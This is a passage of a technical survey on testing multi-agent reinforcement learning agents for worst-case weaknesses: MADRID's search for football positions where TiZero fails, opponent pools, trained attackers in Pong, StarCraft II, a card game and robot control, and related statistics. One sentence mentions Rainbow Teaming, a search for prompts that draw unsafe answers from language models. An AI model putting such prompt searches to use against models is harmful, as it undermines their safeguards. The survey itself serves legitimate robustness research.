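| V | – | 70% | 40% | 55% | 62.5% |
| P | 30% | – | 100% | 65% | 57.5% |
| Zen | 60% | 0% | – | 30% | 15% |

P leads the original tournament and V leads the enlarged one, although no program has changed. The MAESTRO tournament could have a similar bias, because its six other methods are closely related. They use only two ways of choosing levels, with three methods sharing each.

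Balduzzi and colleagues propose a correction called Nash averaging, which weights participants by their share in an equilibrium of a game whose moves are the participants. Copies of a participant split the original's weight. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that this removes the need to decide which participants to leave out, but that later extensions to games with more players did not always keep this property. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) instead reports percentiles of normalised scores for agents that play many games in generated worlds, so weak results remain visible at the low end.

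The round robin does support the narrower claim that MAESTRO's agents do better on average, on unfamiliar levels and against unfamiliar learned opponents, than agents whose training chose levels and opponents separately. It is also more informative than a test against a weak fixed opponent. *Syllabus* (2024) compared the same three ways of choosing opponents in laser tag and found no difference in win rate against a player that moved at random. Its agents trained for only about 65 million steps, compared with about a billion for MAESTRO's, so they may also have had too little time to develop differences.

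The existing matches could provide a rough worst-case figure. In laser tag, 13 levels and opponents from six other methods make 78 combinations, each with 500 episodes, which is enough to identify the lowest results fairly reliably. But the figure would cover only those 78 combinations, and none of the opponents had trained to beat MAESTRO's agents.

### Later joint curricula

MAESTRO is still the usual reference for choosing opponent and level together. *PACE* (2026) calls it the representative method for games with several players and says it also generates cooperative settings, but the original experiments cover only competition. Others have since studied cooperation.

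In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025), the opponent creates the level as the game goes on. An attacker designs enemy units, choosing properties such as lane, health and speed, and the units then follow a fixed script as they advance towards four learning defenders. After 500 episodes in which both sides learned, the defenders survived for an average of 83 steps. Defenders trained against a random attacker survived for 216 steps, but they were facing that much weaker attacker, so the two numbers do not show which defenders are better.

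A study by You and colleagues adapted MAESTRO to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points together for every soup they serve. The second player is a partner instead of an opponent, and each level is a kitchen layout. When agents from different methods cooked together, MAESTRO's did worse than agents trained on random layouts, and its stores of layouts had filled up with easy ones. A version that chose the partners and layouts with the lowest scores did best on all five test layouts with a simulated human partner. With 20 real people, it did best on four of the five.

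You and colleagues conclude that regret is unsuitable for cooperation, but their experiment does not separate regret from their estimate of it. That estimate, positive value loss, rises when a result is better than the agent expected, and these surprises may be larger in easy kitchens, where there are more points to earn. Choosing the lowest scores instead can favour kitchens where nobody could do well. The researchers removed layouts with unreachable equipment beforehand, but they acknowledge that some remaining combinations were too hard to learn from.

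In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents have to meet at either of two goals. They tested each agent in all four combinations of familiar or new partners and familiar or new goal positions. Every method did well when both were familiar. Agents trained with only one set of positions failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by self-play on many positions coped with new goals but did worse with new partners. When both were new, these self-play agents scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners on varied positions.

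A test that changed only the goal positions would have missed the self-play agents' weakness. Testing under all four conditions reveals it with little effort, though each result is still an average over partners and positions. The most successful training method also drew its partners and positions at random, without looking for bad combinations. Its success shows that broad experience with both is valuable, but doesn't show how the agents would do in the worst combination.

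## Searching for football positions where a strong team fails

MAESTRO chose levels and opponents while its agent was still learning. A similar search can test an agent that has finished training. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called MADRID and used it on TiZero, a team that had outperformed all earlier ones in a football simulator. MADRID searches for starting positions from which TiZero does badly and a weaker team does better.

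### The simulator and its scripted bots

The simulator is Google Research Football (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019). Two teams of eleven play under the usual rules, including offside, fouls and cards. A full match lasts 3,000 time steps, or five minutes at ten steps per second. At each step a player can, for example, run in one of eight directions, sprint, pass, shoot or tackle. Outcomes are partly random, so the same shot can go in once and miss the next time.

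The simulator includes a scripted opponent. A number between 0 and 1 sets how fast this bot reacts and makes decisions, with suggested values of 0.05 for easy, 0.6 for medium and 0.95 for hard. In *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out that the setting mainly changes the bot's reaction time and not its strategy. Beating the bot at all three levels therefore doesn't show that a team can handle different styles of play.

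Song and colleagues also trained teams against the built-in bot with several algorithms, and all the successful teams learned much the same tactics, in which one player dribbles through a weak point in the bot's defence while teammates draw defenders away. More generally, good results against some opponents don't prove that a team is strong, because football teams, like the three Go programs in the previous section, can beat one another in a circle (*Fictitious Cross-Play*, 2023).

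### TiZero's results in ordinary matches

In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained a team to play the full game without imitating recorded matches. TiZero controls the ten outfield players, and a simple script controls the goalkeeper. Training took 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics cards.

TiZero's training began with a curriculum of ten difficulty levels. In the first, the players and the ball started close to the goal of a weak opponent, and in the last, TiZero faced a full-strength team. TiZero then trained by self-play, first mainly against its latest saved version and then against all saved versions, favoring those it beat least often. If it beat a version with probability p, it played that version with a frequency proportional to (1 − p)², so a version it beat half the time came up 25 times as often as one it beat 90% of the time.

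Lin and colleagues compared TiZero with six other systems, including the hard bot, two strong rule-based teams and the winner of a 2020 competition with more than 1,000 entries.

| | TiZero | Hard bot |
|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 85.0% | 15.6% |
| Matches drawn | 8.5% | 24.8% |
| Matches lost | 6.5% | 59.6% |
| Average goal difference | +2.27 | −1.06 |
| TrueSkill rating | 45.2 | 24.9 |

*TrueSkill estimates a player's strength from match results. Higher is better.*

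TiZero also entered a public online ranking, where teams play opponents their developers have never seen. In October 2022 it ranked first, with a win rate of 95.8%. This is stronger evidence than a win rate against a single bot, but every match starts from a kick-off. The positions that follow depend on how both teams play, so a strong team may rarely reach the positions it handles badly.

### An archive of starting positions

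In MADRID, a level is a starting position, given by 42 coordinates for the ball and the 20 outfield players. The goalkeepers always start near their own goals.

MADRID uses quality-diversity search, a family of methods that collect many good solutions that differ from one another. A search that kept only the single worst position would soon produce many small variations of one failure. In a test, a "good" solution is a level on which the agent does badly. Samvelyan and colleagues divided the pitch into 160 cells and sorted the levels by the cell in which the ball starts. The full collection, called the archive, contains only the level from each cell on which the agent has done worst so far.

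To estimate regret, the search uses 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training, and the easy, medium and hard bots. Each has its own set of 160 cells, so the archive has room for 51 × 160 = 8,160 levels. The search starts from random positions and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored level and the reference policy that belongs to it.
2. Move the ball and all the players by small random amounts.
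3. Play the new level with the reference policy against TiZero, then with TiZero against itself, and estimate TiZero's regret.
4. Find the cell where the ball now starts. Store the new level there if the cell is empty or if the estimated regret is higher than that of the level already there.

The second step builds on earlier discoveries. If TiZero does slightly worse than the reference policy from one position, moving a defender a few metres may make it do much worse. The experiments used CMA-ME, a refined version of the search that adjusts its random changes based on which earlier ones worked.

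Because the archive sorts levels only by the ball's position, it can discard some of TiZero's weaknesses. TiZero may have two unrelated weaknesses with the ball in the same place, one caused by its defenders and the other by its striker, but the archive keeps only the higher-scoring level for each reference policy.

### Regret measured with a weaker team

Let π_T be TiZero and π_R a reference policy. V(A, B) is team A's average result against team B on a level. A gets 1 if it scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. The level ends at the first goal or after 128 steps, about 13 seconds of play. The estimate is

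estimated regret = V(π_R, π_T) − V(π_T, π_T)

In both terms, TiZero is the opponent. The only difference is who controls the other team.

Suppose the reference policy scores in three of four episodes and the fourth has no goal, so its average is 0.75. From the same position, TiZero concedes once in four episodes and the other three have no goal, so its average is −0.25. The estimated regret is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1.

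The best possible player does at least as well as any reference policy, so if the averages are exact, the true regret in this example is at least 1. It is at most 1.25, because no player can average more than 1. Like true regret, the estimate does not penalise TiZero for missing chances that nobody could take.

This is the first bracket of the exploitability formula, computed for a single starting position with one candidate in place of the best response. A team that loses most full matches against TiZero can still be a better response from one position.

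The scripted bots are useful here, although they are poor opponents for measuring overall strength. When the easy bot scores from a position, scoring there was possible without exceptional skill. The bots also play differently from TiZero. The other 48 reference policies are earlier versions of TiZero and may share some of its mistakes, which the estimate would then miss.

The later versions of TiZero revealed the highest regret, while the bots revealed about as much as versions from the middle of training.

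### Ninety per cent of the archive

Samvelyan and colleagues ran MADRID for 5,000 iterations, which took about eight and a half days. They played every match-up on a level four times and repeated the search with three random seeds. They compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The first only sampled random positions. The second also kept the worst of these in an archive like MADRID's, but never altered a stored level.

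On random positions the average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero did a little better than the reference policies. Regret in the archive of random positions at first rose about as fast as in MADRID's archive, then fell behind. MADRID found high-regret levels all over the pitch, and regret tended to be highest when the ball was near the goal the reference policy was attacking.

On about 90% of the levels in MADRID's archive, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. Overall, the reference policies scored against TiZero in about 70% of episodes. TiZero conceded much less often in its matches. It scored 3.42 goals per match with a goal difference of 2.27, so it conceded 1.15 goals in 3,000 steps. At that rate, it would concede about once in every 20 stretches of 128 steps.

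The search kept only the worst level it found for each cell, so the 90% measures how often the search succeeded, and neither percentage is the share of football positions in which TiZero is weak.

One level had an estimated regret of 1.75, close to the maximum of 2. With four episodes in each of the two match-ups, this means seven of the eight episodes went as badly as possible for TiZero and one had no goal. From this position, the reference policy nearly always scored and TiZero nearly always conceded.

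### Offside passes, own goals and slow runners

To find out what goes wrong, Samvelyan and colleagues watched the levels with the highest regret and described eleven weaknesses.

**Offside passes.** An attacker in the opponents' half is offside when they are ahead of the ball and only one opponent, usually the goalkeeper, is closer to the goal line. TiZero often passes to a teammate who is clearly offside and loses the ball to a free kick. From the same position, the reference policy keeps the ball, runs towards the goal and scores.

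Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules, but Lin and colleagues show examples of it using the offside rule well. Its defenders move up in a line to catch an attacker offside, and a forward times a run to stay onside for a long pass. TiZero's input also directly marks teammates who may be offside, so missing information doesn't explain the bad passes. TiZero has probably learned how to handle offside in common situations, but not a rule that works in every situation.

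**Own goals.** In some positions, a TiZero player shoots at its own goal with no opponent forcing the mistake. Reference policies counterattack from the same positions and often score.

**Slow runners.** TiZero's players sprint all the time. In defence, they mostly try to block an attacker's path and seldom tackle. In one level, an attacker gets past three defenders and scores just by running slowly. The level shows that TiZero's defenders cannot stop a slow attacker and that its own attackers never slow down to exploit this weakness.

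Several of the other weaknesses concern finishing. TiZero shoots from narrow angles, shoots while sprinting, and ignores teammates who have a better chance to score. When the reference policy was a scripted bot, the most common failure was that TiZero hesitated in front of goal until the goalkeeper or a defender took the ball, whereas the bot shot at once and scored.

The list shows that these failures exist, but without counts of how often each one appears in the archive, a developer can't tell from it which to fix first.

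### Could these positions arise in a match?

The search does not favour formations that a real match could produce. It starts by placing players at random over almost the whole pitch, regardless of their roles, and later changes move them by small amounts. A level might therefore have all of a team's defenders standing beside the opponents' goal. At a kick-off, both teams have to be in their own halves, and the chance that 20 randomly placed players satisfy this is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

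MADRID levels also begin with no earlier play. In a match, TiZero's network has a memory of the steps leading up to the current position.

In the levels where TiZero does worse than the reference policies, the cause seems to be something more specific than an odd formation. TiZero had already seen unusual starts in training, both through its curriculum and through a procedure that made all players move at random for a while before training continued. It also did slightly better than the reference policies on random positions, which are at least as strange as those in the archive.

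Whether a position is realistic also matters more for some weaknesses than for others. TiZero sprints all the time, so its trouble with slow attackers and with shots taken at a sprint could appear in any match. In another of the eleven examples, TiZero's whole team runs back to defend while the ball is near the opponents' goal, which leaves one attacker alone. That failure may well depend on a formation that TiZero never gets into by itself. The published examples don't show whether the own goals also depend on unrealistic positions.

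A tester could check this by recording positions from real matches and measuring how far each archived level is from the nearest recorded one. The search could also start from recorded positions and reject changes that move too far from them. With this limit, the search would miss failures that only an unusual opponent could bring about, so a thorough test would report results with and without it.

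### Luck in four episodes

As in the maze tests, choosing the worst results from a few noisy episodes makes an agent look worse than it is. The problem is greater here because each cell keeps the highest of many estimates.

Suppose that on every level in a cell, the reference policy and TiZero each score in 30% of episodes and never concede, so the true regret is zero. With four episodes for each team, the estimated regret for one level will still be 0.5 or more about 12% of the time. If the search tries 30 such levels in the cell and keeps the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 0.64. The reference policy will appear to score in 70% of episodes on that level, and it will appear better than TiZero in practically every cell.

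The 90% and 70% figures are therefore weak evidence by themselves if they come from the episodes that put the levels into the archive. Samvelyan and colleagues do not mention replaying the final levels. According to Samvelyan's thesis, the simulator's randomness accounts for most of the episodes in which the reference policy failed to score. That randomness could also have caused some of the apparent successes.

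The comparison with the simpler archive is better evidence. That archive also kept the highest of many estimates, so luck raised its scores too. MADRID still scored higher, which suggests that altering stored levels helped it find real weaknesses. It may instead have moved towards levels with more variable results, where luck has more effect.

Replaying the archive would settle the matter with little computation. Running twenty new episodes of each of the two match-ups on all 8,160 levels would take about 42 million simulation steps. Kurach and colleagues report that the simulator runs about 140 million steps a day on one six-core computer, though running the players' networks would add to the time.

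### From failed positions to lost matches

MADRID's episodes end after 13 seconds, and no experiment has shown that the weaknesses make TiZero lose full matches. The weaknesses would have to come up often to matter much. TiZero wins by more than two goals on average, so it would usually still win after conceding one more. If a bad position arises in one match out of 20 and TiZero concedes one extra goal each time, its average goal difference falls by 0.05.

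The archive cannot show how often these failures would occur in normal play. Importance sampling could correct the failure estimates for the driving and humanoid agents because the testers knew how likely each level was in normal use. Nobody knows that probability for a football position that a search has altered many times. Checking replays of the 6.5% of matches that TiZero lost would show whether it conceded in the ways the search found.

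The frequencies would also change if an opponent knew about the weaknesses. An attacker can choose to run slowly in any match, but manoeuvring ten opponents into a strange formation is much harder. Running slowly is therefore a more promising way to beat TiZero over a whole match, although Samvelyan and colleagues did not try this. Doing so would resemble the work on opponents trained to win whole games of Go.

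### Later football tests

TiZero was still the standard of comparison in 2025, when Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues published *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games*. Most of them work at the game company Electronic Arts, and they consider 40 days of training impractical for ordinary game development. TiZero's training code wasn't public, so they rebuilt the method with some changes and trained it for about a week. They also trained a second version with extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

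The researchers tested both versions in 50 matches against the medium bot. The version with the extra reward scored with 18% of its shots, compared with 5% for the other, and they conclude that it shoots more accurately. But that version took only about 0.11 shots per match, or five or six in 50 matches. Full matches provide little evidence about finishing when a team shoots so rarely. A MADRID-style test could place the ball in front of the goal thousands of times.

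### Quality-diversity search after MADRID

Samvelyan and colleagues suggested training TiZero further on the levels they had found. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for robots in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*. Their method, Q-DEG, tests controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot arm's movements. Each level sets the positions of the objects, the camera and the lamp, and some colours.

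Q-DEG repairs unrealistic levels. For example, if the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and a random change has moved the bowl far away, a repair program moves the objects just enough to make the instruction correct again. The search also lowers a level's score in proportion to the size of the repair, which steers it towards levels that need none. A football version could repair formations in the same way, but someone would first have to define what makes a formation plausible.

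Like MADRID, Q-DEG plays each level only four times. Zhao and colleagues note that this allows few different scores and therefore many ties. They give each cell a threshold that starts at zero. When a score exceeds the threshold, the search gets credit and the threshold rises by a tenth of the difference, so one lucky score of 0.75 in a new cell raises it only to 0.075. The threshold becomes high only after repeated high scores.

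Q-DEG has no reference policies. To avoid impossible levels, it gives a score of zero to any level on which all four attempts fail. Like the filters that count a level as unsolvable if no attempt has solved it, this rule discards some levels that are very hard but possible. If a controller succeeds on a level 10% of the time, all four attempts will fail in 66% of cases, and Q-DEG will give the level a score of zero. MADRID can keep a level on which TiZero always fails, as long as one reference policy does better.

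The controller succeeds at least once on each remaining level. Zhao and colleagues take its shortest successful attempt on each one, add some of the original training data, and train the controller to imitate the mixture. The retrained controllers did better on new difficult levels than the originals, and better than controllers retrained on levels from a random search or from a search for failures without the diversity requirement. The training also helped when the controllers moved from simulation to a real robot. It therefore seems possible to repair at least some of the weaknesses that such a search finds, though nobody has shown this for TiZero.

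Samvelyan's thesis also applies the method to language models. In this version, called Rainbow Teaming, the archive holds prompts that lead a model to produce unsafe answers. Meta used Rainbow Teaming to test and improve its Llama 3 models.

Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, criticise searches like MADRID for varying one side of a contest while keeping the other fixed. In MADRID, the opponent is always TiZero, so the results depend on that team's weaknesses. Their method, GAME, searches both sides in turn. For example, in a game of cat and mouse, it first collects mice that escape a fixed set of cats in many different ways. It then selects some of these mice and collects cats that catch them in various ways.

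Searching for players on both sides makes scores harder to interpret, because a mouse can get a high score by meeting a bad cat. Anne and colleagues therefore test all the collected players against the same set of opponents before selecting the next round. They prefer players whose results rank these opponents differently by difficulty, since two mice that struggle against the same cats pose much the same challenge. In Pong, cat and mouse, and a game with several pursuers and evaders, this selection produced stronger and more varied players than the original method, which chose players by their behaviour alone.

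Regret can guide a search for opponents as well as positions. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a method that keeps the tested agent fixed and trains another player to make it do badly while a second agent does well in the tested agent's role. As in MADRID, the second agent's success shows that a better result was possible.

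## Finding the worst opponent in StarCraft II, Pong and a card game

MADRID kept TiZero's opponent fixed and searched for bad starting positions. Other tests leave the game unchanged and search for the opponent against which an agent does worst. The easiest way is to play the agent against a collection of existing opponents and record its lowest win rate. Training a new opponent takes more work, but it can find weaknesses that no existing opponent exploits.

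### The lowest win rate in a pool

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on the full game of StarCraft II, with bases and whole armies instead of SMAC's small battles. The agents learned from recordings of about 1.4 million games between people and played no games of their own during training. Each tested agent faces a pool of seven opponents, made up of the "very hard" built-in bot and six agents trained by the researchers. It plays all seven on ten maps, and each side gets one of the game's three races at random.

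The paper calls its worst-case measure robustness and prints this formula, where f(p, q) is the probability that agent p beats opponent q:

robustness(p) = 1 − the smallest f(p, q) in the pool

This must be a slip, because an agent that always lost to one opponent would get a perfect score. The text below the formula describes robustness as one minus exploitability, with higher scores being better. The published scores fit that description and not the formula. AlphaStar Final, the agent that DeepMind presented in 2019, won practically every game and has a score of 100%, where the formula would give 0. The correct measure is the plain minimum:

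robustness(p) = the smallest f(p, q) in the pool

| Agent | Win rate against the bot | Elo rating | Worst win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with search | 95% | 1578 | 50% |
| Emphatic Offline Actor-Critic | 97% | 1563 | 43% |
| Offline Actor-Critic | 98% | 1548 | 43% |
| Fine-tuned behaviour cloning | 95% | 1485 | 36% |
| MuZero Supervised | 92% | 1425 | 30% |
| Behaviour cloning | 88% | 1380 | 25% |
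| Built-in bot | 50% | 1000 | 3% |
| AlphaStar Final (not in the pool) | 100% | 2968 | 100% |

*Behaviour cloning means imitating the recorded players.*

Win rate against the bot predicts the other columns poorly. Fine-tuned behaviour cloning and the top agent both beat the bot 95% of the time, but their worst win rates are 36% and 50%.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, almost reproduce the worst win rates. They predict that p beats q with probability

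1 / (1 + 10^([rating of q − rating of p] / 400))

Behaviour cloning is 198 Elo points below the top agent, so it should win 24% of their games, and its worst win rate is 25%. For every agent in the table, the predicted win rate against the top agent is within five percentage points of the worst win rate. The worst opponent in this pool therefore seems to be the strongest one, and the worst win rate adds little to the Elo rating.

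The scores also depend heavily on which agents are in the pool. If Mathieu and colleagues had included AlphaStar Final, the worst win rates of their own six agents would have dropped to about zero. The six agents share a network design and all build on imitation of the same recordings, so they may share weaknesses that none of them exploits. The measure also averages over races before it takes the minimum, so an agent that always lost one of the nine race pairings and won the rest would lose only a ninth of its games against that opponent.

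### The opponent missing from the pool

Suppose an agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, and the pool contains a player that always plays rock, one that always plays scissors and one that picks its moves at random. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Tested agent | Always rock | Always scissors | Random | Worst result | Always paper (missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
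| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Average result per round.*

In this pool, the agent that always plays rock has the same worst result as the random player, which no opponent can exploit, and a better average. A player that always chose paper would beat the rock agent every round, but the pool does not contain that player.

Rock-paper-scissors is a non-transitive game, which means that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. A single rating per player can't describe such results. If one player always chose rock, another paper and a third scissors, a tournament among them would give all three the same Elo rating. Those ratings would predict even matches, although one side would win every round of each match. A pool of opponents for a non-transitive game therefore needs a player for every weakness, whereas in a transitive game one very strong player is enough to reveal each agent's worst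 result.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a large pool can miss. Its 43 bots come from two programming competitions in the early 2000s. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, so a bot can look for patterns in its opponent's moves. A bot's score is the rounds it won minus the rounds it lost.

For each bot, the researchers recorded the largest average margin by which any member of the pool beat it. They then trained eight new opponents against it, using two learning algorithms with four settings each, and recorded the best result. Averaged over all the bots, the largest margin was 316 points per match for the pool and 420 for the trained opponents. The pool's margin was about 75% of the trained opponents' margin, although many programmers had contributed to the pool. The 420 figure is a lower bound, because another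 trained opponent might have won by more.

Average and worst results differed much more here than in the StarCraft II pool. A bot called PhasenBott won by an average of 232 points but lost by 112 to its worst opponent. Another, Shofar, won by only 152 on average, but no bot beat it by more than 17.

Lanctot and colleagues also trained an agent against the 43 bots and a copy of itself. It won by 258 points on average and lost by at most 11 points to any bot. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the agent was tested against the same bots it had trained against. In a separate experiment, a learner trained on 33 of the bots won by 120 to 130 points against the other ten. When it trained and played against the whole pool, it won by about 220.

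Luck can also make a safe agent look exploitable. A random player's worst result should be zero, but one test measured a loss of 9.3 points. By chance, a match against a random player typically ends about 26 points from zero. The average of 50 such matches is typically still about 4 points from zero, and the largest of 43 such averages is usually about 8.

### A new opponent for a Pong agent

Training an opponent doesn't require someone to have written the right bot first. Timbers and colleagues checked their learned best responses in small games, where the exact exploitability is known, and their measurements approached it. In large games, their method learned to exploit both weak and strong agents, including one based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go.

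*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) used a trained opponent in Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles and the first to 21 points wins. The researchers trained a standard agent with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each move, for 45 million steps against the game's built-in opponent. The agent perfected a shot towards the upper or lower part of the screen that this opponent could not return.

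Robustness here means how hard it is for a new opponent to learn to beat the frozen agent. The tester plots the new opponent's score as it trains, and a flatter curve means a more robust agent. Against the standard agent, the new opponent reached the full 21 points within about a million steps, compared with the agent's own 45 million.

The researchers compared this agent with others that had trained by self-play. In one method, an agent faced a random choice from five recently saved versions of itself. In the other, it faced only its predecessor, and moved on once it averaged more than 15 points over ten matches. With both methods, later versions were harder to learn to beat than earlier ones. The last versions beat the standard agent with average scores of 20.4 and 20, after little more than half as much training.

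The self-play agents also seem to have learned more about the game. He and colleagues used a linear model to predict where the ball would land from the activity in each network's last layer. The model explained 41% of the variation for the standard agent and 55% and 57% for the two self-play agents.

Learning speed is a useful measure when a real opponent would have limited time to adapt, but it differs from exploitability. One agent might lose 60% of its games after its opponent has trained for a million steps, and never lose more than that. Another might rarely lose until six million steps, when the researchers compared scores, and then lose every game. The second agent would look more robust in that comparison. A flat learning curve can also mean that the opponent's learning algorithm is bad.

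### Attacking a card-game champion

Legends of Code and Magic is a card game made for AI research. Each player picks a deck of 30 cards from a newly generated set of 120, then tries to reduce the opponent's health to zero. Neither player can see the other's hand. ByteRL, an agent from ByteDance, won the game's 2022 competition by a large margin.

Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, trained attackers for the battle part of the game and let ByteRL choose the decks. They first trained a network to imitate ByteRL, using 110,000 matches ByteRL had played against itself, and this copy won 42.4% of games against the original. They then improved it through reinforcement learning against the frozen ByteRL. To make learning easier, they limited the number of card sets that could come up.

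| Card sets in the game | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker that started as a copy | 90% | 82% | 80% | 80% | 73% | 54% |
| Attacker that started from scratch | 81% | 78% | 81% | 72% | 53% | 42% |

*Attacker's win rate against ByteRL, averaged over five training runs.*

The 90% figure therefore applies to a narrower game than the one ByteRL had learned. An attacker that practises on 32 card sets can memorise which cards ByteRL is likely to hold, but it can't do this when the cards are new.

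The 54% in the last column could mean that ByteRL is harder to exploit when the cards vary more, or that the attacker needed more training. The second row shows that too little training was at least part of the problem. A perfect copy of ByteRL would win half its games, so an attacker that wins only 42% is not a best response.

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, repeated the attack on 32 card sets and then used it against a new kind of agent. Unlike ByteRL, which chooses each move directly with its network, Rubin's agent first plans several possible turns. It guesses the opponent's hidden cards many times, simulates a reply for each guess, and picks the plan with the best average outcome.

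| Agent | Win rate against ByteRL | Attacker's final win rate | Attacker's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | about 50% | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 guesses | 50.5% | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search with 64 guesses | 56.6% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

In the second row, the agent is about even with ByteRL head to head, but a trained attacker's win rate is 28 percentage points lower against it than against ByteRL. A tester with only the head-to-head result would have no reason to prefer either agent.

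The comparison in the table is imperfect because the agents had different settings in the two kinds of test. Both head-to-head results come from search agents that made 64 guesses without knowing the opponent's deck. When the attackers played against them, the search agents knew the deck. In another test, that knowledge raised the win rate against ByteRL to 59.6%, so the attacked agents may have been stronger than ByteRL rather than equal to it. Rubin also notes that nobody has attacked the version that played under official competition conditions, and that this version is probably easier to exploit.

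### Luck in the games and luck in training

A win rate from a limited number of games is uncertain. If an agent's measured win rate over n games is p, the 95% margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

For an agent that wins about half its games, the margin of error is ±10 percentage points after 100 games, ±3 after 1,000 and ±1 after 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many games.

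Rubin's agent won 51.35% of its games against ByteRL under the official rules and time limit. A lead this small over 1,000 games would not have shown which agent was better. Rubin therefore fixed the number of games at 10,000 in advance, which gave a range of 50.4% to 52.3% for the win rate. Without search, the same network won only 26.8% of its games.

The 28-point difference between the attackers' win rates is far too large to come from luck in the games. But the margin of error does not cover luck in training, and Rubin trained only one attacker against each agent. In the earlier study by Haluška and Schmid, repeated runs with the same settings gave quite different results. With 512 card sets, for example, two of the five attackers that started as copies reached a 75% win rate. Reducing this uncertainty would require more training runs, not more test games.

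The agent with 64 guesses was easier to exploit than the one with 16, although more search would normally make an agent stronger. A single run per agent also can't show whether this 7-point difference is real or the attack on the 16-guess agent just went badly.

A real attacker would keep the best version from its training, so the peak win rate is in principle more relevant than the final average. But, as with the worst maze levels, the tester should run new games with the selected version before reporting its win rate.

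### How many attackers are enough

The choice of learning method can matter more than the number of runs. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) compared attack methods against the same frozen agents in four games between simulated bodies. In Kick And Defend, where one player shoots at a goal and the other defends it, an ordinary opponent beat the frozen agent 28% of the time. Opponents trained with four attack methods won 48%, 80%, 85% and 89% of the time. A tester who tried only the weakest method would have underestimated how often an attacker could beat the agent.

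Which opponent is worst can also depend on how draws are counted. In a wrestling match between four-legged bodies, the ordinary opponent won 39% of its games and the trained attackers won between 2% and 10%. But the attackers trained with three of the four methods had learned to draw, and they avoided defeat about 80% of the time, compared with 56% for the ordinary opponent.

The training settings matter even within one attack method. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* describes attackers that slightly alter what a simulated robot observes. They are not opponents in a game, but training them raises the same question of how long to search. The researchers trained robots with six defence methods and attacked each one with 432 versions of the same attack, which differed only in their training settings. They then compared the strongest 5% of attackers (about 22)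 for each defence. These groups had few settings in common, so settings that worked well against one defence often failed against another.

A tester therefore can't tune an attack on one agent and reuse the settings for the rest. That agent would look worse than the others only because the attack was tuned against it. Every agent should also face the same number of attackers, because each additional attacker can lower the measured minimum but never raise it.

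Suppose that 5% of the possible settings would produce a strong attacker. The chance that a random selection of n settings contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Settings tried | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one strong attacker | 30% | 51% | 76% | 94% |

The researchers tried random selections of these four sizes with another attack method. None produced a stronger attack than the full set of 432 settings, but the larger selections came closer. A few dozen settings may therefore be enough for a rough estimate. The complete evaluation used 2,328 attackers of three kinds per agent and took about 8,300 processor-hours for each type of robot.

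Trying many settings of one attack cannot replace trying a different kind of attack. The table shows two defences for a walking robot, the paper's own method (Advis) and an older one (PA-ATLA).

| Defence | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 2,155 |

*Reward under the strongest attacker of each kind. Higher is better.*

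PA-ATLA ends up behind because of its weakness against Robust SARSA, although a test with SA-RL alone would have put it far ahead. The final reward difference of about 500 is uncertain because rewards varied a lot between episodes and training runs.

### The single worst attacker or the worst few per cent

The paper recommends the minimum and the CVaR over the strongest attackers, because a mean or median can hide catastrophic failures. The minimum alone can be too conservative when occasional failures are acceptable, since a developer may then care more about how an agent copes with a broad range of strong attacks than about the single worst of the 432 settings.

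The share of attackers included in the average can change how defences rank. On the same walking robot, Advis did better than another defence, SA-Reg, when the average covered the strongest 2% of attackers or fewer, but worse when it covered more.

CVaR also has a statistical advantage, since an average over 22 attackers depends less on one lucky evaluation than the minimum does. But the percentage has a less natural meaning here than it does for mazes, where the worst 1% is a share of the levels a generator produces. A list of attackers contains whatever settings the tester decided to try, so the share of strong attackers on it doesn't show how common they are among real opponents. If the tester added 432 useless attackers to the list, the worst 5% would grow from 22 attackers to 43, and the agent's CVaR would probably improve while the minimum stayed the same.

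The minimum is the better measure if a real opponent could run the same search and use the best attacker it found. CVaR is better when opponents have time for only a few attempts, or when the tester mainly wants a stable comparison between agents.

### Separate scores for strength and robustness

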